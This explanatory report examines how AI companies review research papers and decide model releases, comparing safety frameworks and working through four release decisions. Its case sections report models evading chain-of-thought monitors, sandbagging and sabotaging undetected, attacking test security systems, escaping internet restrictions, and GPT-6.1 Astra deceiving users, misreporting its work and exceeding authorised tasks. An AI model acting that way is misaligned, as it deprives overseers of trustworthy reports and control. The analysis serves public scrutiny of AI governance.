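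None of this settles a complaint about quality, such as Dean's, because a company may properly refuse to put its name to a bad paper. But the reviewer should check whether favourable papers have had to meet the same standard and whether a correction would be enough.

### Safeguards against misuse of the review

Companies may have internal protections that outsiders don't know about, but the public examples are few and incomplete.

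The most useful safeguard is to separate the people who judge hazards from those who protect the company's reputation. Conjecture's policy did this by leaving reputation out. A large company will reasonably want its press office to prepare for questions and its lawyers to check for customers' data. It can let both read a paper and correct factual errors, while letting only the hazard reviewer withhold it as dangerous. Google seems to be doing the opposite. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that the company is transferring its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs, which has raised fears for the team's independence.

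Authors also need written reasons that they can keep and answer. Google's feedback to Gebru fell short of this, by her account. Scientific journals often keep reviewers anonymous, so Google had an argument for not naming individuals, but authors should at least know whether an objection comes from a scientist or from the press office. Google required authors to give two weeks' notice, and reviewers should have a matching deadline so that they can't bury a paper by delaying it. If the press office misses its deadline, the paper should go ahead without its comments.

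Letting authors appeal to someone outside the company is only a proposal. A scientist with no shares in the company could read the disputed paper in confidence and state publicly whether the hazard justified withholding it. Without such an appeal, an author who loses the argument internally may have to resign and speak out, and some contracts forbid criticism even after resignation. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes a clause that bars some of Google DeepMind's British staff from ever criticising the company. After protests in autumn 2026, Google said it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and it dropped the restriction on former employees from new contracts. Current staff want Google to remove it from existing contracts as well, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

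British law already overrides such a clause when a worker makes a protected disclosure, for example about a crime or a danger to health and safety. An unwelcome forecast of job losses would probably not qualify. One employee suspected that the clause was unenforceable but would still intimidate people.

Another proposal is for each company to publish a count of the research papers it withholds. OpenAI has a partial equivalent for outside evaluators. It told Reuters that they can disclose whether it made major redactions to their reports. A company's count should also include papers whose conclusions changed at a reviewer's request, because a count of withheld papers alone would have missed all three papers that Google altered in 2020.

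Outsiders can't get this information by counting publications. According to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues found that 166 of 317 AI companies valued at over $1 billion had never led a published paper. The study has not been peer reviewed, and Xu notes that it left out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies often announce their work. A company with no papers may be hiding its results, publishing them elsewhere or doing no research worth reporting.

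The count would also miss studies that nobody started. Reviewing projects at the outset makes sense for hazardous work, but it also lets managers stop an awkward study before it produces a result. Medicine has a partial remedy. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials publicly before enrolling patients, so that others can notice if the results never appear. An AI company's economists could likewise register their question and method before looking at the data. Managers could still refuse to approve the study, but once they had approved it, they would find it much harder to quietly drop a paper with unwelcome findings.

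## Deciding whether to release a product

A model is harder to review than a research paper because its developers can learn what it can do only by trying it. Most of the work in a release decision therefore goes into gathering evidence. Staff forecast and test the model's abilities, test its safeguards, and write a risk assessment. Other people then check that assessment before anyone decides who gets the model.

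### From the forecast to the review

A company should forecast which dangerous abilities a model might have while it is still in training, because engineers may need months to build filters and secure the weights. Staff base the forecast on earlier models and on checkpoints of the new one. Anthropic's first safety policy asked for tests that left a sixfold margin in scale before a model reached a dangerous level. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped that number, conceding that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. OpenAI had little warning with its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that results from the previous few days meant it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had them, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Even a vague forecast helps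 if the company builds safeguards for the worst result in the range.

Once the model exists, testers need to find out the most it can do for a skilled user. They should switch off its safeguards, give it tools and let it try many times. Suppose it succeeds at a dangerous task one time in ten. A tester who tries once will probably record a failure, but an attacker who can recognise a correct answer and tries 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). In a 2024 review of its own record, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts, though it thought it was unlikely to have missed much.

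Anthropic also found that testing every three months had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly, so it changed the interval to six months. A launch date also pushes teams to test less thoroughly, and a longer interval doesn't relieve that pressure. Before the sales team chooses a launch date, the company can decide how long testing will take, and it can postpone the launch if the testers get the model late.

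By the time someone compares the results with a threshold, people know which reading of the threshold would allow the launch. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold if overall AI progress stays steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch runaway acceleration, which is a sensible reason for the wording. But the company had said in February that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked, and outsiders can't tell whether a new definition is better or just makes releases easier to justify. A company could address this by reporting its results under both the old and new wording for a year after each change.

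Safeguard testers want to know how long a determined person would need to get round the safeguards, and whether the company would notice. Anthropic aims for its own staff to be better at finding ways round its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding them. Safeguards also cost money. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent, which gives a team short of chips a reason to monitor less. A company should also decide beforehand how sure it needs to be that the safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify this and so commit OpenAI to little.

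In its risk report, Anthropic uses the test results to argue how risky its models are. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the report must state how much danger remains from each threat, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public. Authors who know the launch date may shape the report to fit it, so they should state before the last test results arrive which results would change their conclusion.

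Reviewers can do much less if people are already using the model. Under Anthropic's policy, when the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than the models it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and employees may keep using the model in the meantime. OpenAI became stricter after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August, it acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that developing and testing models internally carries risks. By November, OpenAI was reviewing models before employees used them, training its frontier models without live internet access, and having teams of its strongest models try to break out of their training environment.

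### Choosing how far to release

The answer to a release request is rarely a plain yes or no.

| Option | Main benefit | Main danger that remains | Can the company reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release and no internal use | Time to fix faults | Thieves steal the weights | Yes |
| Internal use only | Employees find faults in daily work | The model speeds up the company's research or does damage inside it | Yes |
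| A few vetted customers | Real use by people the company knows | A customer misuses the model or shares access | Mostly |
| General release with some abilities blocked | The public gets most of the value | Users get round the blocks | Partly, since rivals have seen the product |
| General release | The widest use and scrutiny | Misuse on a large scale, and the strongest push to rivals | Partly |
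| Open weights | Anyone can study and adapt the model | Anyone can remove the safeguards | No |

Keeping a model for internal use can speed up AI development more than launching it, even though it looks more cautious. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk said in September 2026 that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce hype, but it would also leave the company with a better research tool than anyone outside knew about, and customers would get nothing. A company that keeps a model internal to avoid speeding up AI development should bar its use in AI research, or at least estimate how much it helps that research.

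Releasing a model only to vetted customers makes sense when its dangerous ability also has a defensive use. For instance, a company can give a model that finds security flaws first to people who maintain important software, so that they can fix the flaws before attackers get a similar tool. Blocking an ability works best when few honest users need it.

Whoever approves a limited release should set the conditions for widening it at the same time, because customers and sales staff will soon treat wider access as a promise. The accounting assistant, for example, invented an entry in 4 of 100 test months. After engineers fix the fault, the company gives the assistant to 100 vetted firms for three months while accountants check every entry. If they find no invented entries in those 300 months of bookkeeping, the company can be fairly confident that the assistant invents entries in fewer than 1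 per cent of months. At a rate of 1 per cent, the chance of finding none would be only about 5 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰), assuming that faults occur independently.

The company should define the conditions for withdrawal just as precisely. It might again limit the product to vetted customers if accountants confirm two invented entries in any month, and it should name the person who can order this without a meeting. It should also keep an older version running, since managers will hesitate to switch off a product if hundreds of small firms would lose their accounts.

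### What the safety frameworks cover

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Four of the most prominent frameworks differ in age and in the dangers they cover.

| Framework | Version and date | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research |
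| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | 2, April 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | 3.1, April 2026 | Misuse, loss of control, automated AI research |
| Meta, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* | 2, April 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |

OpenAI's text is the oldest, and the company had apparently not published its promised rewrite by early December 2026. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although OpenAI placed Astra in its highest category because of that danger.

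Anthropic's policy differs from the others mainly in separating what the company promises from what it thinks every developer should do. For a model that automates AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to make a strong argument that even a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises narrower work, such as ambitious security research and keeping logs of all critical AI development. It says it cannot commit to the wider recommendations on its own.

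The policy sets a threshold for automated AI research that can be crossed in two ways. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if two years' worth of AI progress happens in one, plausibly because of automation, and progress seems likely to accelerate further. If computing power and better algorithms together normally give a ninefold gain each year, this would mean a gain of roughly 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year.

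The companies have also moved in different directions on protecting their models from theft. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring one of its security standards to cover sophisticated insiders, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users. The 2026 version of Google's framework added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes this change but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

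### Adding hype to the release form

All four frameworks list misuse and loss of control among the dangers that could stop a release, and most also list automated AI research. None lists hype or the acceleration of rivals. Automated research speeds up AI, but those clauses concern a model that does the research itself, so they would not cover a chatbot launch that led a competitor to merge its laboratories.

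Anthropic's policy comes closest to the subject. If the company justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models pose similar risks, its risk report must discuss the benefits, if any, of "advancing frontier capabilities", but the policy doesn't require it to discuss the harm that might result. Yet Anthropic's CEO recognises that harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that leading the industry helps Anthropic raise its rivals' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

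OpenAI would probably not count hype as a new category of risk. According to The Decoder, the company tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Hype could plausibly accelerate AI development, and the effect is hard to reverse because nobody can take back money that investors have given a rival. But the acceleration is also hard to measure, since two informed people put the effect of ChatGPT anywhere between one week and sixteen weeks. OpenAI's criteria also apply to what a model can do, while hype comes from a launch and its publicity.

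A company has some reason to leave hype out of its release decisions. Safety frameworks deal with catastrophes, and if a company held back a useful product to delay powerful AI by a few hours, its customers would lose more than anyone gained. Managers could also use the worry about rivals to excuse a delay they wanted for other reasons. These objections count against letting concern about hype block a release, but they are weaker against asking about hype, which takes an afternoon and would let the company notice the rare launch with a large effect.

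A company that wanted to ask would have to extend its review from the model to the launch, including the demonstration, the price and the date. Someone outside the sales team would need to make the estimate. The question on the release form could read:

> How many days sooner would this launch bring more powerful AI, here and at rival companies, than starting with vetted customers or waiting three months? What are the low, central and high estimates? Which rival is most likely to respond, and how? What would customers and the public lose under each slower option?

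The form also needs a rule for what happens after someone fills it in, or people will forget about it. As a starting point, the company could file any form with a high estimate under two days without further discussion. If the high estimate exceeded a week, the person approving the launch would have to explain in writing why a slower option was worse. The accounting assistant, at less than a day, would go ahead. A product that might make a large competitor reorganise would need a full discussion.

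### When a rival releases first

All these steps assume that a company will hold back a product if it decides the product shouldn't be released. This is hardest when a competitor has released a comparable product with weaker safeguards, and the frameworks treat that case differently.

Anthropic's promise to delay depends on how far ahead of its competitors it is. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If competitors are about as advanced, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument, it promises to match their safety and to delay until it does. It says it would also strongly consider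 pausing in other cases.

OpenAI may "adjust" its safeguard requirements if another laboratory releases a high-risk system without similar protection, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). Under the conditions in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI must confirm that the danger has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

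Google and Meta have made related arguments. Google acknowledges that its security measures provide their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. Meta's 2025 framework based its threshold on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's earlier release could keep a new model below it.

Such clauses have a serious justification. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, a company that withholds its model prevents little harm. It also loses customers, and with them the money and influence it could have used for safety research. Anthropic loosened its policy for much the same reason, though it admits there that the situation the policy guards against "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky, who pushed for the change for about a year, noted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic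 had always kept the right to drop its commitments if others did not make similar ones, but he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. One commenter on the post wrote that Anthropic employees had told him to hold the company to the policy as an explicit commitment.

Each company can cite the others as a reason to release. Suppose several companies are a few months apart, as the leaders usually are, and all adopt Anthropic's wording. None has a clear lead, so none has to delay for that reason. If none can yet show that it has contained the danger, the promise to match careful rivals lapses too, and every company is free to go ahead. Similarly, if five models give an attacker equal help, each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change almost nothing, although withdrawing all five would remove the help. Axios' *AI labs face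 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

OpenAI's requirement to stay safer than the rival should prevent two companies from repeatedly weakening their protections in response to each other, but only if they judge each other accurately. Imagine that companies A and B both score 80 on a scale of protection, and each thinks the other is 10 points worse than it is. A believes that B is at 70 and cuts its own protection to 71. B then believes that A is at 61 and cuts to 62. A now believes that B is at 52 and can cut to 53, with each company still thinking it is the safer one.

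A company can limit the damage by relaxing only the safeguard that a rival's release has made pointless. If a free model already explains a certain attack, refusing to explain it achieves little, but the company still has as much reason to protect its weights and watch for sabotage. Before the launch, it should also announce that it is using the clause. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* sharply criticised Anthropic's retreat but still preferred it to "silently changing the RSP right before a release". The mistaken judgements in the example of A and B need a different remedy, in which someone both companies trust inspects each of them.

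### The call to pace the frontier

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei, signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he argued that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up.

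Amodei gave two reasons for pacing AI development: the growing use of AI to build its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Each company would host embedded evaluators to check whether it followed its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models.

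The order matters because companies are unlikely to keep an agreement they cannot check. The agreement may also be illegal. Competition law generally forbids rivals to restrict output together, and customers could see a joint delay as such a restriction. Felstead warned in June 2026, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that US antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination need government support.

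On 30 November the head of Anthropic proposed that Congress write the limits into law. Companies would have to assess risks before internal training as well as before release. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones, and the government could block a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that a single company's retreat from voluntary promises is enough to put the public at risk. A law would address the competitor problem better than any clause in a company's framework, because a company could not exempt itself by pointing to a rival.

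Anthropic also took some steps alone. It plans to try a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law. It also postponed the first phase of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. If its closest rival is four months behind, the delay uses up about a third of its lead. Investors seem to have taken the news calmly. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reported that Anthropic's shares rose more than 10 per cent that day, though they were recovering from a fall the week before.

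A few hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for shared standards and for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, but did not say who would enforce them. InfoCom reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Both companies have thus slowed down when no rival had agreed to, which weakens the claim that competition makes slowing down impossible, though each chose the length of its own delay.

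Critics disagree about what should replace that discretion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei's November proposals partly address this objection because they would give the government power over his company. They do not satisfy Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

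In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind the proposals. He argues that by racing to build the best models, Anthropic pushes other companies both to copy its safety practices and to race. Amodei concedes that a company can raise its rivals' standards without being in first place, though less effectively. If so, staying in first place is a weaker reason to release a product than Amodei's strategy suggests.

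## Four release decisions worked through

In 2022 Amodei passed up a chance to put Anthropic ahead of its competitors. Outsiders can follow that decision and three from 2026 fairly closely, from the first test results to the aftermath. Most of what they know comes from the companies, which have explained their reasons but rarely said who argued for what.

### An early Claude, 2022

Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot, Claude, about three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* attributes the decision to hold it back to Amodei. He had little to guide him, since Anthropic didn't publish its first safety framework until 2023 and nobody knew how the public would react to a chatbot this good.

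Public accounts mention only two options, releasing Claude or withholding it. On a podcast in February 2026, Amodei said Anthropic had feared that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave it too little time, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). NDTV also reports that he expected other companies to feel pressure to launch their own models without proper safety checks. So he was worried about speeding up AI development, not only about what customers might do with Claude.

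Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive", and TIME put the likely cost at billions of dollars. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT came out, and by then it had lost the lead.

Admirers of Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back say the company gave up a fortune to avoid starting a race. Sceptics reply that the race began anyway, so the sacrifice achieved nothing. One critic guessed, with about 30 per cent confidence, that OpenAI built ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If so, Anthropic kept Claude from the public but not from the rival whose reaction mattered most. No published evidence supports the guess, though, and OpenAI could have felt pressure from Anthropic even while Anthropic was showing restraint.

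Christiano estimated that ChatGPT caused one to four weeks of acceleration by drawing public attention less than four months early. His estimate gives a rough idea of what the delay could have achieved. If an early Claude would have caused the same excitement three months before ChatGPT did, holding it back prevented about three-quarters as much acceleration, or between five days and three weeks. Habryka's higher figures would give six to twelve weeks. Both ranges are probably too high, because few people had heard of Anthropic and its chatbot might have attracted much less attention.

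The decision passes Karnofsky's check, since a wish to commercialise successfully would have favoured a launch. Still, Amodei told the story in 2026, when a reputation for caution was useful to Anthropic, and the company hasn't published anything written at the time that would confirm his reasons. He was less certain when he spoke to TIME, saying "I suspect it was the right thing to do" but also that it was "not totally clear-cut". One reason for doubt is that ChatGPT also alerted regulators to dangers he had worried about for years, and an early Claude launch might have done so a few months sooner.

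### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic's next well-known refusal concerned what people could do with Claude Mythos Preview. Tests had shown that the model could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little guidance. According to Particle News, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system, for 27 years, and another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16. In *Project Glasswing*, a guide to the model's system card, hugobowne adds that the model did so well in the practice hacking contests companies use as tests that the contests could no longer measure its improvement. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that only the most skilled human security researchers were better than the model.

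Anthropic ran these tests itself and stood to benefit from an impressive result. But outsiders can check a claim about a flaw in public code more easily than most claims about AI, because the people who maintain the code can look for the flaw.

Anthropic has not named the person who made the decision. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company had to rely on judgement. In the system card, as quoted by WaveSpeed, Anthropic said it decided against general availability because of the model's "large increase in capabilities". A general release could have helped attackers exploit the flaws before anyone had repaired them, while keeping the model entirely internal would have left the flaws in place.

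On 7 April Anthropic chose a course between these and announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work. These included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Fortune (2026) reported that about 40 others responsible for critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and another $4 million for open-source security groups. It monitored these users for misuse but did not block their requests, because a filter that stops an attacker from testing a flaw would also stop a defender.

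Anthropic gave up the income from a general launch. Smaller security firms outside the programme went without the tool, while Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors, could use it. Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes was its first for a model it was not selling. The card let outsiders examine the case for the restriction, and it also showed rivals what a model could now do. Announcing that the model was too dangerous for general release brought publicity, as a similar announcement had for GPT-2.

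Anthropic widened access in two steps. It first added more organisations to the project, and estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. It said an important reason for hurrying was that cheap, fast models with powerful hacking abilities were "around the corner". Then on 6 October Anthropic (2026) opened a programme with three levels of access, to which security professionals can apply. Each level offers the company's most capable models, including a successor called Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocks on security work. The original partners move to the Specialized Access level.

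An application process is fairer than an invitation list, which tends to favour large companies. But it also creates more ways access could leak, and someone has to keep checking the people who have it.

Anthropic was right to hurry. On 7 August, four months after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said that it might have a model with critical hacking abilities. The two companies measure such abilities differently, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the defenders' head start was short. How much they gained depends more on how many flaws they repaired in that time than on how many the model found.

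### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a written rule for this danger. Its Preparedness Framework rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

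On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it told the public the next day. Acting without proof was sensible, because waiting would have left staff using a possibly Critical model under weaker controls.

OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter requirements, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. It also set monitors to read the model's chain of thought and interrupt risky actions. Separately, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it had stopped some training for two weeks. It held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, until it was satisfied with their security. It restarted the largest run on 28 August.

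By 1 September OpenAI had firmer evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Since those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws discovered more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a website's code. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it broke out of a protected browser to run commands on the computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating.

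The rating allowed a release only with stronger safeguards, and OpenAI judged that it had them. Its framework leaves the release decision to the CEO or his designee, but the company has not said who signed it.

OpenAI chose to sell the public a version of Astra with some abilities blocked and give the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, rather than limit the model to vetted organisations as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, customers could use Astra to review code for security but not to create attacks. Trusted users in a programme called Daybreak would get more abilities later.

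The launch began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations in that programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). One day later, Business customers and Pro subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month were also getting the model, according to Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A first stage this short may help engineers manage demand, but it gives a company almost no time to learn from early users.

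OpenAI's case for releasing Astra depended on several layers of protection. The model refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because about one request in twelve still got past the model's training, OpenAI also used filters and watched for suspicious accounts.

In another test, OpenAI baited the models with very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of completing the tasks. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page published two days later, gives 48 per cent for Sol on what seems to be the same test, and again zero for Astra. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence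 of observed failures did not establish reliability in other settings. Customers should have had that caution on launch day, when the zero was a selling point.

The most worrying finding was that Astra, when testers told it to evade the monitors, could deliberately do badly on a test without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledged that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI replied that these results came mostly from tests in which it had asked the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer rules overall. Both points are fair, but one of the main safeguards had become weaker just as OpenAI was relying on it for its first Critical model.

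OpenAI gave up time and computing power for these protections and accepted that they would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. Nearly four weeks passed between the public notice and the launch. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, later found that in simulations Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that these tests did not touch real systems. The result still supports OpenAI's caution of 9 September, because Astra never misbehaved in an earlier test designed to tempt it but did worse than its predecessor in this one.

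### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

On 28 September, 25 days after launching Astra, OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Internal tests had found that the model deceived users more often than its predecessor, sometimes by misreporting what it had done, and that it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Mint also reports that the model used outside tools when this was unsafe.

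The model was also less likely to give up when a task became difficult, a fault OpenAI calls "laziness". That improvement may be connected to the new problem, since a model that keeps going no matter what has more chances to overstep its instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on reporting its work to users, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

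OpenAI has not published that standard or said who applied it. It could have launched the model with tighter monitoring, as it had done with GPT-6 Astra, or fixed it before October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that OpenAI instead planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions.

The timing was bad for OpenAI, because Anthropic released a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the same day, and OpenAI's annual developer conference opened the next. OpenAI still had an upgrade to show there, having moved its cheaper model, Sol, to version 6.1, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*.

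Launching would have been risky for other reasons too. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. OpenAI had also stopped training its most capable models after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions on 20 September. That agent ran on a different model, but the pause may have prevented OpenAI from fixing GPT-6.1 Astra quickly.

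The September incident also tested the controls OpenAI had introduced in August. Its monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before staff stopped the run. If the rule giving teams 30 minutes to show that an alert was false applied to this run, staff took about five times the allowed time.

Karnofsky's check gives a less flattering result here than for the early Claude. Businesses don't want an assistant that misreports its work, so a company interested only in sales might also have held GPT-6.1 Astra back. The decision is evidence that OpenAI will miss a launch date over a fault users would notice, but weaker evidence that it would withhold a model that pleased its customers and endangered everyone else.

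OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after shelving version 6.1. It had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days away from listing its shares.

The new model had some of the same weaknesses. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors. OpenAI had found that the model was easier to manipulate and adjusted what it would refuse.

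thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because models that recognise tests make the results less trustworthy. The argument is plausible, although nobody can tell from the published scores how large the effect is. Readers face a more basic problem in judging the November release, which is that OpenAI rejected one model partly for how it reported its work and then released another with a known fault in the same area. The omissions may be much milder than the deception in version 6.1, but only someone with the results for both models could confirm that.

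### Thresholds, judgement and hype

| Model | What settled the decision | Result | Was acceleration a stated reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude | Amodei's judgement | Held back until March 2023 | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's judgement of hacking tests | Selected organisations only | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | A written threshold, then OpenAI's judgement of its safeguards | Public release with some abilities blocked | No |
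| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's judgement against an unpublished standard | Shelved, with version 6.2 released instead | No |

Only GPT-6 Astra's release depended on a threshold that its developer had published beforehand. Under that threshold, Astra needed stronger safeguards, but people still had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. Anthropic had no such threshold for Mythos Preview and restricted it more tightly, so a published threshold doesn't guarantee a more cautious decision.

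OpenAI's threshold also gave staff a reason to pause work before the evidence was complete, and gave the public 25 days' notice of the final rating. Outsiders could compare the test results with the threshold's wording and object if they disagreed. They can't do this for GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty about its own work, because OpenAI's framework doesn't include that among the main dangers. OpenAI could publish the rates of deception and unauthorised action that it will accept, and report each new model's results against them.

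Four cases are too few to show how often companies hold back releases, and these four are a biased sample. Companies have reason to publicise their restraint, and there is little to report about a launch that nobody questioned.

Concern about hype influenced only the first decision. In 2026 both companies considered what their models might do, but neither cited the effect on rivals as a reason for its choice. This omission is most striking for GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to help build better AI. OpenAI analysed serious dangers, including models that corrupt research or run without permission, but even a model that behaves perfectly could speed up AI development.

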